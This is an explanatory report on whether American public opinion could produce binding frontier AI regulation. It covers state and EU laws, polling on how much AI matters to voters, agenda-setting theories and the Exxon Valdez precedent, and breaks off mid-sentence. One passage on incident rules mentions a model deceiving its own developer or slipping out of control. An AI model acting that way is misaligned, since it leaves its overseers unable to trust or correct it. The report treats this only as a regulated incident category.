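# When Public Opinion Could Force Binding Regulation of Frontier AI

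## From public opinion to binding law: terms and starting point

Frontier AI regulation is the part of technology law that places duties on the companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union's rules for these companies began to apply in August 2025. Three American states enacted laws between September 2025 and July 2026, but the United States Congress had passed none by December 2026. Polls find that most Americans want AI regulated. Forecasters and political strategists have named several things that might turn this support into a federal law, including a serious AI accident, a wave of job losses, local anger at data centers, an election and a crisis with China.

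### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, together with the few companies that train them. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes the models as "the most advanced and costliest" and gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. The models that fit this description change as the technology improves, and a statute needs a fixed test, so legislators have settled on the amount of computation used in training. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. Computation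 is only a proxy for capability, so a developer that reached the same capability with less of it would fall outside the law. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will also cover models that are nowhere near the frontier.

Binding regulation means legal duties on developers that, unlike voluntary pledges, carry penalties or orders. Before any American law required it, the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks, documents in which a company sets out how it assesses its models for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. New York's legislators acknowledged this in the opening findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, but objected that not every developer gave consistent and sufficient information. Under the act, a large developer must publish a framework, and if it fails to follow that framework, the attorney general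 can sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The company still writes the framework, so it largely chooses its own obligations. Neither the New York act nor the Illinois one sets a level of risk above which a developer must hold a model back.

Salience is the weight a person gives an issue compared with other issues, especially when voting. AI has low salience for someone who tells a pollster that it needs rules but votes based on grocery prices. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. That would be high salience, but the answer doesn't separate voters worried about runaway AI from voters worried about a data center being built near them.

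A trigger is an event or trend that could make AI salient enough to move legislators. On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials regarded a woman close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a Chinese intelligence asset. Within a month, Lau and colleagues write, members of both parties were pushing to add stricter chip export limits to the annual defense bill. Much of the language came from bills already before Congress when the story broke.

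### The chain from opinion to law

Six things have to happen before public opinion becomes a law that binds frontier developers:

1. People hold an opinion: they think that government should regulate AI.
2. They come to care about it, enough for it to compete with prices or health care when they vote.
3. Politicians fear losing votes over it.
4. The issue reaches the agenda, which means that party leaders and committee chairs give it time that other bills also want.
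5. A bill gets past each veto point, a stage at which someone can stop it, such as a committee, a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto.
6. The text binds frontier developers, and not only some other group.

A break at any link stops the process, however strong the others are. The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of each link's chance of holding, given that the earlier links held. If each of the six links had an 80% chance, a figure chosen only for illustration, the whole chain would hold about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If public opinion is treated as settled, as the polls suggest, the figure rises only to about 33%. A shocking event could strengthen several links at once, which is why triggers get so much attention.

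In California, regulation stopped at a veto point in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill the legislature had passed to prevent catastrophic harms from frontier models. He then convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. The bill that followed, SB 53, was "much narrower than its predecessor", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and took "a very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

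New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in mid-2025. Technology companies pressed for changes, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendment cut the maximum penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation $3 million instead of $30 million. Voters who would notice a veto are unlikely to notice a 90 percent cut in penalties some months after the signing.

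We also cannot assume that voters forced through the existing state laws. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) traces the Californian law to the expert report. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, so voters hardly needed to force it on the company. These laws show that frontier statutes can pass, but they are much weaker evidence of what voters can compel when the industry strongly opposes a bill.

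### Laws in force or enacted by December 2026

| Law | Effective dates | Who faces the main fines | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026; some provisions January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
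| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

The European law has the most force on paper. Since August 2025, providers of the most advanced models have had to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU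 AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). These powers extend to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters, including OpenAI and Anthropic (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The EU has postponed the act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but not these powers. Whether the Commission has enough staff to use them is less certain. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the projected staff and budget of the Commission's AI Office inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

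Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three state laws share one template. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell a state office about critical safety incidents. California and Illinois also protect employees who disclose dangers. The New York and Illinois acts define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an outside party with no financial interest in the company. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state to do so.

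Of the three state laws, only California's is in force. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review, and the state's emergency services office runs a portal for incident reports (Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*). In all three states, fines require a suit by the attorney general, and they are small compared with European ones. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, while a repeat violation in New York or Illinois costs at most $3 million. New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement, but the civil penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

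The incident rules also affect what voters hear. In New York and Illinois, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its own developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, as they are in California under the text in LegiScan's *CA SB53*. New York and Illinois must produce yearly reports with anonymized, aggregated information, starting in January 2028 and January 2029 respectively. These laws therefore inform officials far more than voters, who will still learn of accidents mostly from the press or from companies' own disclosures.

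There is no federal statute on frontier AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year have come from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, and the leading House bill on frontier developers is still being revised. At the Illinois signing in July, Governor JB Pritzker blamed members of Congress "captive to special interests", the Springfield Business Journal reported. He was promoting his own law, but Congress may be where public opinion fails to become binding law. Crowell & Moring, reviewing the same law, judged federal legislation unlikely in the near term and described the three state laws as effectively a national compliance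 standard. Voters have since given Democrats majorities in both chambers of the Congress that meets in January.

### The American case and two questions

The question is most open in the United States, and the answer matters most there. Newsom's office counts 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies in California alone; the figure is promotional, but the concentration is hard to dispute. A federal law would reach those companies at home, whereas a company that dislikes European rules can at least consider keeping a product out of Europe. Congress could also pass a statute that displaces the state laws, an effect known as preemption. The New York and Illinois acts both provide for a developer to meet state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, if one ever exists, though in New York this covers incident reporting only. The European Union, which already has a law, and the United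 Kingdom, which has yet to pass one for frontier developers, are useful mainly for comparison.

Whether a trigger would produce a law is a separate question from whom that law would bind, but people who talk about "AI regulation" in general tend to merge the two. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that an economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. When he published the count in November 2025, California was the only state with a comprehensive frontier safety law. The other 130 or so laws bound somebody else or dealt with another subject. A single statute can also bind both frontier developers and other businesses. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has also imposed transparency duties on businesses that provide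 or deploy certain AI systems, and many of these businesses will never train a frontier model.

The Nvidia scandal may well end in a law. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties have voiced support for adding chip restrictions to the defense bill. One proposal under discussion, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. These restrictions would apply to companies that sell chips or rent out computing power, and would create no new obligation for OpenAI or Anthropic to test a model, report an accident or hold back a release.

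## How many people want AI rules and how much it matters to them

Pollsters can measure both what people think about AI rules and how much the issue matters to them, but each needs its own question. In 2026, Americans clearly leaned toward restraining AI. On how much the issue mattered, one network's surveys produced answers of 3% and 56% within a few weeks because the two questions asked for different things.

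### What people agree to

By Election Day, two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it, according to the NBC exit poll figures in NDTV Profit (2026). In an exit poll, interviewers at polling places ask people who have just voted whom they chose and which issues mattered most, as ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) explains, and pollsters now add phone and online interviews. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) put the expected national sample at more than 75,000. With a sample that large, sampling error hardly matters, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from how the questions are worded and who agrees to answer.

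People can expect AI to cause harm without wanting a law to regulate it. A poll published before the midterms by Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic data analyst David Shor, included questions closer to policy. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, respondents chose between federal help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for American tech companies to out-innovate the rest of the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60% chose help for workers. Among those who had backed Kamala Harris in 2024 the share was 67%, and among Trump voters it was 50%. On a second question, 55% agreed that there should be a limit on what tech companies earn from AI and that the companies should bear the cost of American jobs lost to it. That was nearly double the share who supported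 letting companies profit as much as the free market allows.

The wording probably inflates both results. In the first question, anyone who wanted American leadership in AI also had to accept layoffs and corporate profits. In the second, the companies pay for everything. Still, half of Trump voters did not choose the option of beating foreign competitors, so the sentiment isn't confined to one party.

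The remedies matter more here than the percentages. Congress could satisfy these respondents with a tax on AI profits or a fund for displaced workers, and neither would require a developer to test a model or report an accident. Broader questions don't specify a remedy. In a November 20–23 poll, Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 US citizens whether AI was advancing too quickly or too slowly and whether regulation of it should increase or decrease. Someone who answers "increase" may be thinking of fake videos, children's chatbots, electricity bills or human extinction, and only some of these worries lead to duties on frontier developers.

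Many people worry about AI, but similar shares worry about other economic issues. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults conducted July 6–12. In the survey, 49% were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 56% for gas prices, 54% for electricity prices and 44% for people being unable to find work. Democrats worried more than Republicans about AI, though the gap was smaller than on health care or housing costs.

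### How the question shapes the priority

Open-ended questions are the hardest test for a new issue because nothing prompts people to think of it. In the same July survey, Pew asked registered voters which "one issue" they would most like to hear candidates for Congress in their district talk about. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) lists every answer that reached 4%: economic issues (29%), government ethics and reform (9%), immigration (7%), health care (5%), foreign policy (4%) and Trump (4%). AI is not on the list. So although nearly half of adults were very concerned about AI in the economy, fewer than 4% of registered voters named it as the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss.

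AI may not come up much more often when people can name several priorities. AP-NORC polled 1,146 adults on December 4–8, 2025, for *2026* (2025) and let them name up to five priorities for the government. About seven in ten named something economic, 44% immigration and 41% health care. The published summary doesn't mention AI, though it covers topics down to abortion and women's rights, at 4%. This is weaker evidence than Pew's because a summary can leave out small categories. Distrust of government is also a leading concern. AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reported that about a third of Americans rated politics and government as the country's top issue in a Gallup survey conducted from March to October 2025.

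Giving poll respondents a list of issues prompts them to consider ones they would not have thought of, but they can't choose an issue that isn't on it. In CNN's exit poll, according to The Blaze, 39% of voters chose the economy as their top concern, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. Those figures add up to 100%, so AI was apparently not an option, even for anyone who voted solely because of it.

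Removing an option from a poll question can also raise the shares for the others. Navigator Research's *Navigator Update Battleground Toplines 02.23.2026* (2026) reports what voters in competitive House districts chose as Congress's top priority, combining first and second choices. In September 2025, 28% picked government corruption. The February 2026 column has no figure for corruption. Over the same period, threats to democracy rose from 29% to 37% and inflation from 26% to 34%. The list of districts also changed, and opinions may have shifted over the winter, but some voters who would have picked corruption probably chose the closest remaining option.

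Even one pollster's series may not be comparable over time. YouGov asks people which of several issues is the most important to them. Until June 2025, it had them rate each issue first, then choose among those they had rated equally important. Since then it has shown the whole list at once. In the Economist/YouGov survey of September 25–28, 2026, YouGov instead asked a "most important problem" question and sorted the answers into categories, which Economist/YouGov (2026) lists as "coded".

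When pollsters ask about issues one at a time, people can call all of them important. In Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), which covers April 20–26, 74% of adults rated the role of money in politics a very big problem, 73% the affordability of health care, 66% inflation, and 64% each the federal deficit and the parties' inability to work together. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported before the midterms that clear majorities of both parties' voters called the future of democracy very important to their vote, though the economy came first.

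*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in the NBC exit poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. Lau and colleagues describe the question as covering AI and data centers together, while Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centers. If the second description is right, the 56% is weak evidence about demand for rules on AI models. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. The American networks have long pooled much of their exit polling, so this may not be independent confirmation. On the same kind of question, CBS News found that about nine in ten voters called corruption a major factor, roughly as many as said so of the cost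 of living.

Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, ahead of guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. The ranking shows where AI stands relative to other issues, but not how many votes it could move.

| Poll | What respondents were asked to do | Result for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | Name one issue for candidates to discuss | AI below 4% |
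| NBC News, October 2026, reported by Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) | Say which issue facing the country is most important | AI data centers, 3% |
| *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), Reuters/Ipsos, October 29 to November 2 | Rate the importance of limiting data center construction | 42% "very important" or "the most important issue" |
| Daniller and colleagues, July 2026 | Rate their concern about AI's role in the economy | 49% very concerned |
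| NBC exit poll, reported by Nazzaro and Frazin | Say how far data centers influenced their vote | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| Blue Rose, reported by Gizmodo | Weigh 39 issues by importance | AI 29th |

The same voter could sincerely give most of the answers in this table without changing her mind. She might name groceries when asked for an issue in her own words, and choose the economy when shown a list. She might also say that limiting data centers is very important because her electricity bill has gone up, and tell an interviewer after voting that data centers were a major factor. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults found a similar pattern in a single sample. While 42% of registered voters rated limits on data centers as very important or the most important issue, 48% said the cost of living was the top issue deciding their vote. Another 26% said democratic norms and 13% immigration,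 which left 13% for everything else, including AI.

Each form of question predicts something different. Answers in people's own words show what a campaign can talk about without explaining it first. "Most important issue" answers give a rough estimate of how many people might choose a candidate based on AI. The estimate is rough because a voter who cares most about prices, but sees no difference between the parties on them, may decide on her second concern. Ratings show which positions are dangerous for a candidate to hold, and they work best when the issue stands alone on the ballot, as it did in November's local data center measures, nearly all of which passed. Rankings are most useful for following a trend. But they average over everyone, so an issue that most people find fairly important can outrank abortion or guns even if far fewer voters would abandon a candidate over it.

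### From support to votes

A short calculation links these figures to what a politician fears:

votes moved = voters × share for whom the issue decides × net direction of those voters × share who would otherwise have voted the other way

Among voters who choose a candidate based on AI, net direction is the share who prefer one candidate minus the share who prefer the other. If 70% prefer the candidate who favors rules and 30% prefer the opponent, the net direction is 40%.

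The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100,000 people vote and 70% of them support AI rules, but the candidate who favors rules is on course to lose by 52,000 to 48,000.

1. AI decides the vote for 3%, which is 3,000 people.
2. They split 70 to 30, like everyone else, so the net push toward the candidate is 40% of 3,000, or 1,200 people.
3. Of those, 40% would otherwise have voted for the opponent. That leaves 480 votes moved.

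Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so 480 switches cut the deficit by 960, from 4,000 to 3,040. The candidate still loses, although 70,000 people agree with her on the issue. Even if support for rules were unanimous, the 3,000 would produce 1,200 switches and she would lose by 1,600.

The candidate needs 2,000 voters to switch to erase her deficit. With the other numbers unchanged, she gets them if AI is the deciding issue for 12.5% of people, about four times the earlier 3%, and she wins if the share is any higher. At 3%, the issue can tip only a contest decided by less than about one percentage point.

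Actual polls fall on both sides of that threshold. If the 3% in NBC's October poll is the share of voters whose choice depends on the issue, AI data centers hardly matter outside the closest races. If the right figure is the 23% who told the exit poll that data centers were "crucial", the issue would move 3,680 votes in this example, easily enough to win the race. The true share is probably much closer to 3%, because voters can call several issues crucial when only one or two decided their vote. Majorities of young voters, Latinos and women also called the cost of living crucial, according to CBS News (2026). People also tend to explain a vote afterwards with whatever reasons the interviewer offers.

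The last term in the formula is easy to overestimate. Daniller and colleagues found that only 3% of Republicans and Republican leaners planned to vote for a Democrat for Congress, and only 2% of Democrats and Democratic leaners planned to vote for a Republican. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports survey researchers' August poll of 1,000 adults. Among opponents of data centers, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican, and opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after the researchers accounted for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But many of those opponents would have voted Democratic anyway, and the association cannot show how many would have voted differently. If that share were 20% in the example instead of 40%, the threshold would double to 25%, and even the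 exit poll's 23% would fall short.

If the 3,000 who care most came mainly from the 30% who oppose rules, the candidate would lose more votes than she gained by backing rules, even though 70% of people support them. The formula leaves out people who turn out, or stay home, because of AI. Each of them changes the margin by one vote, while a voter who switches candidates changes it by two.

### Why support stays shallow

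For most people, AI policy has no obvious effect on their own lives. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier, but nearly three-quarters did not. When AI does affect voters, the effect is often indirect. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that voters' main objection to data centers is higher electricity prices, and that anger about data centers adds to the wider anger about the cost of living. If so, AI matters to voters partly because prices do. Concern about AI could grow quickly this way, but lower power bills would satisfy many of these voters without any new duties for the companies that train models.

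Voters also struggle to tell the parties apart. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while Democrats led by 14 points on health care and Republicans led by 43% to 29% on crime. Someone who cares about AI but sees no difference between the candidates can't vote on the issue, so her direction in the formula is zero. Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, and Reason similarly argues that this was because both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set a Democrat apart. That's plausible, but the same result would appear if the ads didn't persuade anyone.

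People find it easier to want AI rules than to picture them. A ban on a building is easy to imagine, but a safety framework, an outside audit or a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is hard to picture and harder to judge. In the August survey, opponents of data centers explained their opposition in their own words. 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry, including one who said that AI should be better regulated and proven safe before large-scale deployment, while 28% mentioned the environment.

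Finally, respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI needs more regulation. Even the Blue Rose questions, which forced a choice, placed the burden on tech companies. A harder test would be to ask whether people would accept a more expensive chatbot, a delayed medical tool or slower progress in the race with China in exchange for safety rules. Support might well hold up. But opponents of a bill will spend heavily to publicize these drawbacks, and a poll that omits them can't show how many supporters would remain.

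### How quickly salience can rise

None of these reasons is permanent, and the strongest argument against dismissing the 3% is that public concern about an issue can grow very fast. According to Reason, data centers were practically a non-issue as recently as 2025, and hardly anyone would have named them as a top concern in 2024. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 Heatmap poll that still found the public evenly split over them, with 44% in support, and describes the later mood as outright opposition. Blue Rose also found that AI had risen more than any other issue, although an issue that starts near the bottom has the most room to rise.

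Concern about older issues can swing widely. In Pew's ratings, the share of adults calling illegal immigration a very big problem rose from 28% in June 2020 to 48% in April 2021, and from 43% to 72% among Republicans. Concern about gas prices rose from 34% to 56% between January and July 2026, during the war with Iran, and by late October the war itself ranked among voters' leading priorities, alongside the economy and health care (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The move from 3% to 12.5% in the invented race is smaller but harder than it looks, because a "most important issue" share, unlike a rating, can rise only if another issue's share falls.

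Public concern about an issue can also fade quickly. The share of adults who called unemployment a very big problem dropped from 50% in June 2020 to 23% in May 2022. AP-NORC found that the share of people naming women's rights or abortion as a government priority fell from 16% to 4% in a year. To protect a bill until it becomes law, concern about AI would have to last through delays like the half-year between the RAISE Act's passage and its signing.

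Legislators may act before any votes move, since the third link depends on their fear of voters. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of being on the wrong side of voters than of pro-AI spending. He was arguing for his own side, but a legislator who reads that data centers influenced 56% of voters can't easily check how many of them would have switched. Campaign professionals do try to check, and Reason reports that shortly before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly, and that some candidates had begun to talk about them less.

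## How sudden events lead to legislation

A disaster can draw public attention to an issue within days, but Congress usually takes years to pass a law. Political scientists have several theories of how some events still lead to laws before the public loses interest, and in most of them advocates' earlier work matters a great deal.

### Why a window opens

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the most influential of these theories in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He divided policymaking into three streams that run largely independently of one another:

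- **Problems** are conditions that officials have come to think government should fix. Statistics, complaints about existing programs and disasters all draw attention to them.
- **Proposals** are ideas that specialists in agencies, universities and congressional offices draft and revise, often for years before anyone else takes an interest.
- **Politics** covers the national mood, election results, changes of administration and pressure from organized groups.

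A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that Kingdon meant his theory for cases where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Someone therefore has to persuade officials that a particular proposal is the answer, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They invest time and reputation in a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to. The proposal often has to come first because attention tends to shift suddenly to another problem before officials can consider options from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

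An alarmed public wants action but rarely has specific provisions in mind, so legislators use existing text. Whoever wrote that text has largely decided whom the law will bind, as with the chip export limits proposed after the Nvidia story.

Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, calls the events that can open a window for legislation "focusing events". Such an event is sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible greater harm. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. Officials and companies therefore have no time to settle on an account of it before voters hear the news. An incident disclosed through the confidential reports that state AI laws require would not qualify, since officials would know about it before the public.

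Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A standing community of engineers and seismologists used each earthquake to argue for safer buildings and more research. Hurricanes had a much weaker community of this kind, and after them Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. Oil spills did the most to change the agenda, because the damage was visible and environmental groups were ready to use it. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 drew enormous attention, but few people could see any damage, and supporters of nuclear power could argue that the reactor's containment had worked. An AI company whose safeguards stopped an attack partway through could likewise argue that they had worked.

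### How attention fades

An event also starts a clock. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described what happens to public interest in a domestic problem over time. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, called this the issue-attention cycle and gave it five stages:

1. Before the public notices, the problem exists, and some experts are already alarmed.
2. After a dramatic event, people become alarmed and also confident that government can solve the problem quickly.
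3. People gradually realize how much a solution would cost, and that some of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about the problem, and a newer issue usually takes its place.
5. The problem settles at a lower level of attention, with occasional revivals.

If Downs is right, polls that are taken just after a disaster and don't mention costs will overstate how much support remains when Congress votes.

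He thought problems were more likely to go through the cycle if they harm a minority much more than the majority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and do not excite people for long. A problem that hurt most people every day would hold their attention by itself. Concern about prices follows that pattern much more closely than concern about AI models does.

Downs was less pessimistic about the institutions that a burst of attention creates. He argued that agencies and programs set up in the second stage almost always persist, and gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, the federal anti-poverty agency of the 1960s. Congress replaced that agency in 1975 and closed its successor in 1981, so "almost always" was too strong. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tests the claim more broadly and finds that government organizational activity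 peaks during or just after the peak of public concern. This supports the idea of a short window but doesn't show that the measures adopted at the peak were strong.

### Long stability and sudden change

Baumgartner and Jones tried to explain both slow adjustment and abrupt change in policy with a single theory, which they called punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. They looked at policy over decades because a study of a few years would usually find only one of the two patterns.

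Most of the time, they argue, a small group of agencies, committees and affected businesses runs a policy area with little outside interest. Congressional committees can handle many such areas at once, but party leaders can deal with only a few. When an issue reaches the leaders, new committees claim a role, outsiders join in and the public may come to see the subject differently. Policy can then change more in two years than it did in the previous twenty.

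Friction explains why change comes in bursts. Each veto point adds resistance, so moderate pressure produces almost no change, while pressure strong enough to get through can produce a large one. The volume containing True, Jones and Baumgartner's *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* reports that an institution's friction accounts for most of the pattern in its decisions. A decade without a federal law is therefore weak evidence that the next year will bring none. The theory is much less useful for predicting when a burst will come or which way it will go, and a crisis could equally well lead to looser rules.

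### Crises that have no single date

These theories work best for events with a clear date, like a shipwreck or an explosion. Many serious harms build up over months, and the public may tire of them before they peak. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) revised the idea of a focusing event to cover long crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic. In a long crisis, legislators act while the harm is still growing and nobody knows its final size. Running figures, such as daily deaths, partly replace the single shocking image that draws attention after an accident.

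A long crisis gives advocates more time to draft a bill, so having one ready on the first day matters less. But opponents get the same time, and people can get used to bad statistics. Job losses from AI would probably unfold this way.

### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

The supertanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on March 24, 1989, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on August 18, 1990, but Congress had already been working on the law for 14 years when the spill happened. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) gives an insider's history of that work. Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat, chaired the House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee and had been a sponsor of the bill since 1975.

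Existing federal law covered oil spills piecemeal. A 1970 act made spillers liable for cleanup costs up to a limit, and later laws added separate funds for oil from the Alaskan pipeline, offshore ports and offshore drilling. States had their own rules. In 1975 the administration sent Congress a study and a draft bill for a single national system. The committee's version made spillers liable up to a cap and created a fund, financed by a small fee on each barrel of oil, to pay for the rest.

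Jones's committee approved a bill in every Congress from then on, and by 1988 the full House had passed a bill in five of those Congresses. The 1977 vote was 322 to 59. The Senate passed bills twice. None became law, mainly because the two chambers could not agree on preemption, that is, whether to override the states' own cleanup funds and liability laws. Supporters of preemption wanted one predictable system for shippers and insurers. Opponents did not want a federal cap to replace stricter state rules.

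Other obstacles also delayed the oil-spill bill. In 1980 the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, turned Congress's attention to hazardous waste. The hazardous-waste bill included the oil-spill provisions until House and Senate negotiators dropped them. The Reagan administration opposed the oil bill from 1981 until it changed its position in 1984.

Large spills kept happening throughout this period, as Jones recounts:

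| Spill | Oil lost, in US gallons | What Congress did next |
|---|---|---|
| Argo Merchant, off Nantucket, December 1976 | 8.5 million | House and Senate passed different bills, the second ten days before the session ended |
| Amoco Cadiz, off France, March 1978 | 68 million | Created a fund for offshore drilling spills only |
| Ixtoc I well, Bay of Campeche, Mexico, June 1979 | 125 to 140 million | House passed a bill; negotiators dropped the oil provisions from Superfund |
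| Exxon Valdez, Alaska, March 1989 | about 11 million | Passed the Oil Pollution Act |

Size doesn't explain why the Exxon Valdez spill led to a law. Two of the three spills of similar or greater size happened off foreign coasts, and winds carried much of the oil from the third, the Argo Merchant, out to sea. The Exxon Valdez polluted American beaches, and television cameras filmed the damage. NOAA (2015), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, says pictures of oiled birds and sea otters shocked the nation and helped bring about the law.

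By March 1989 most of the preparation was complete. In 1986 Congress had enacted a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel for the fund, on condition that another law set the fund up, and it had later extended the deadline for that law to the end of 1990. According to NOAA's timeline of the act, Jones introduced his latest bill, H.R. 1465, on March 16, eight days before the spill. Senator George Mitchell of Maine introduced a Senate bill eleven days after the spill.

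The spill made legislation a priority for House Democratic leaders, who met with Jones and agreed to bring a broad bill to the floor. Jones writes that members had stopped saying "Oil spills can happen" and begun to say "Look at what happened in Alaska." Earlier versions of the bill had dealt mostly with who pays after a spill, and the new one also covered preventing and responding to spills.

The dispute over state liability laws continued after the accident, and in June 1989, three months later, Jones's committee voted 26 to 16 to override them. The Senate passed its bill on August 4 and the House on November 8 (Crow, 1990, *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*). Negotiations between the chambers then stalled. The Texas Observer (1990) blamed two provisions. Oil interests opposed requiring double hulls, which give a tanker a second layer of steel, and they wanted the bill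 to preempt stricter state laws. In June 1990, during the negotiations, the tanker Mega Borg caught fire in the Gulf of Mexico and spilled oil near Galveston.

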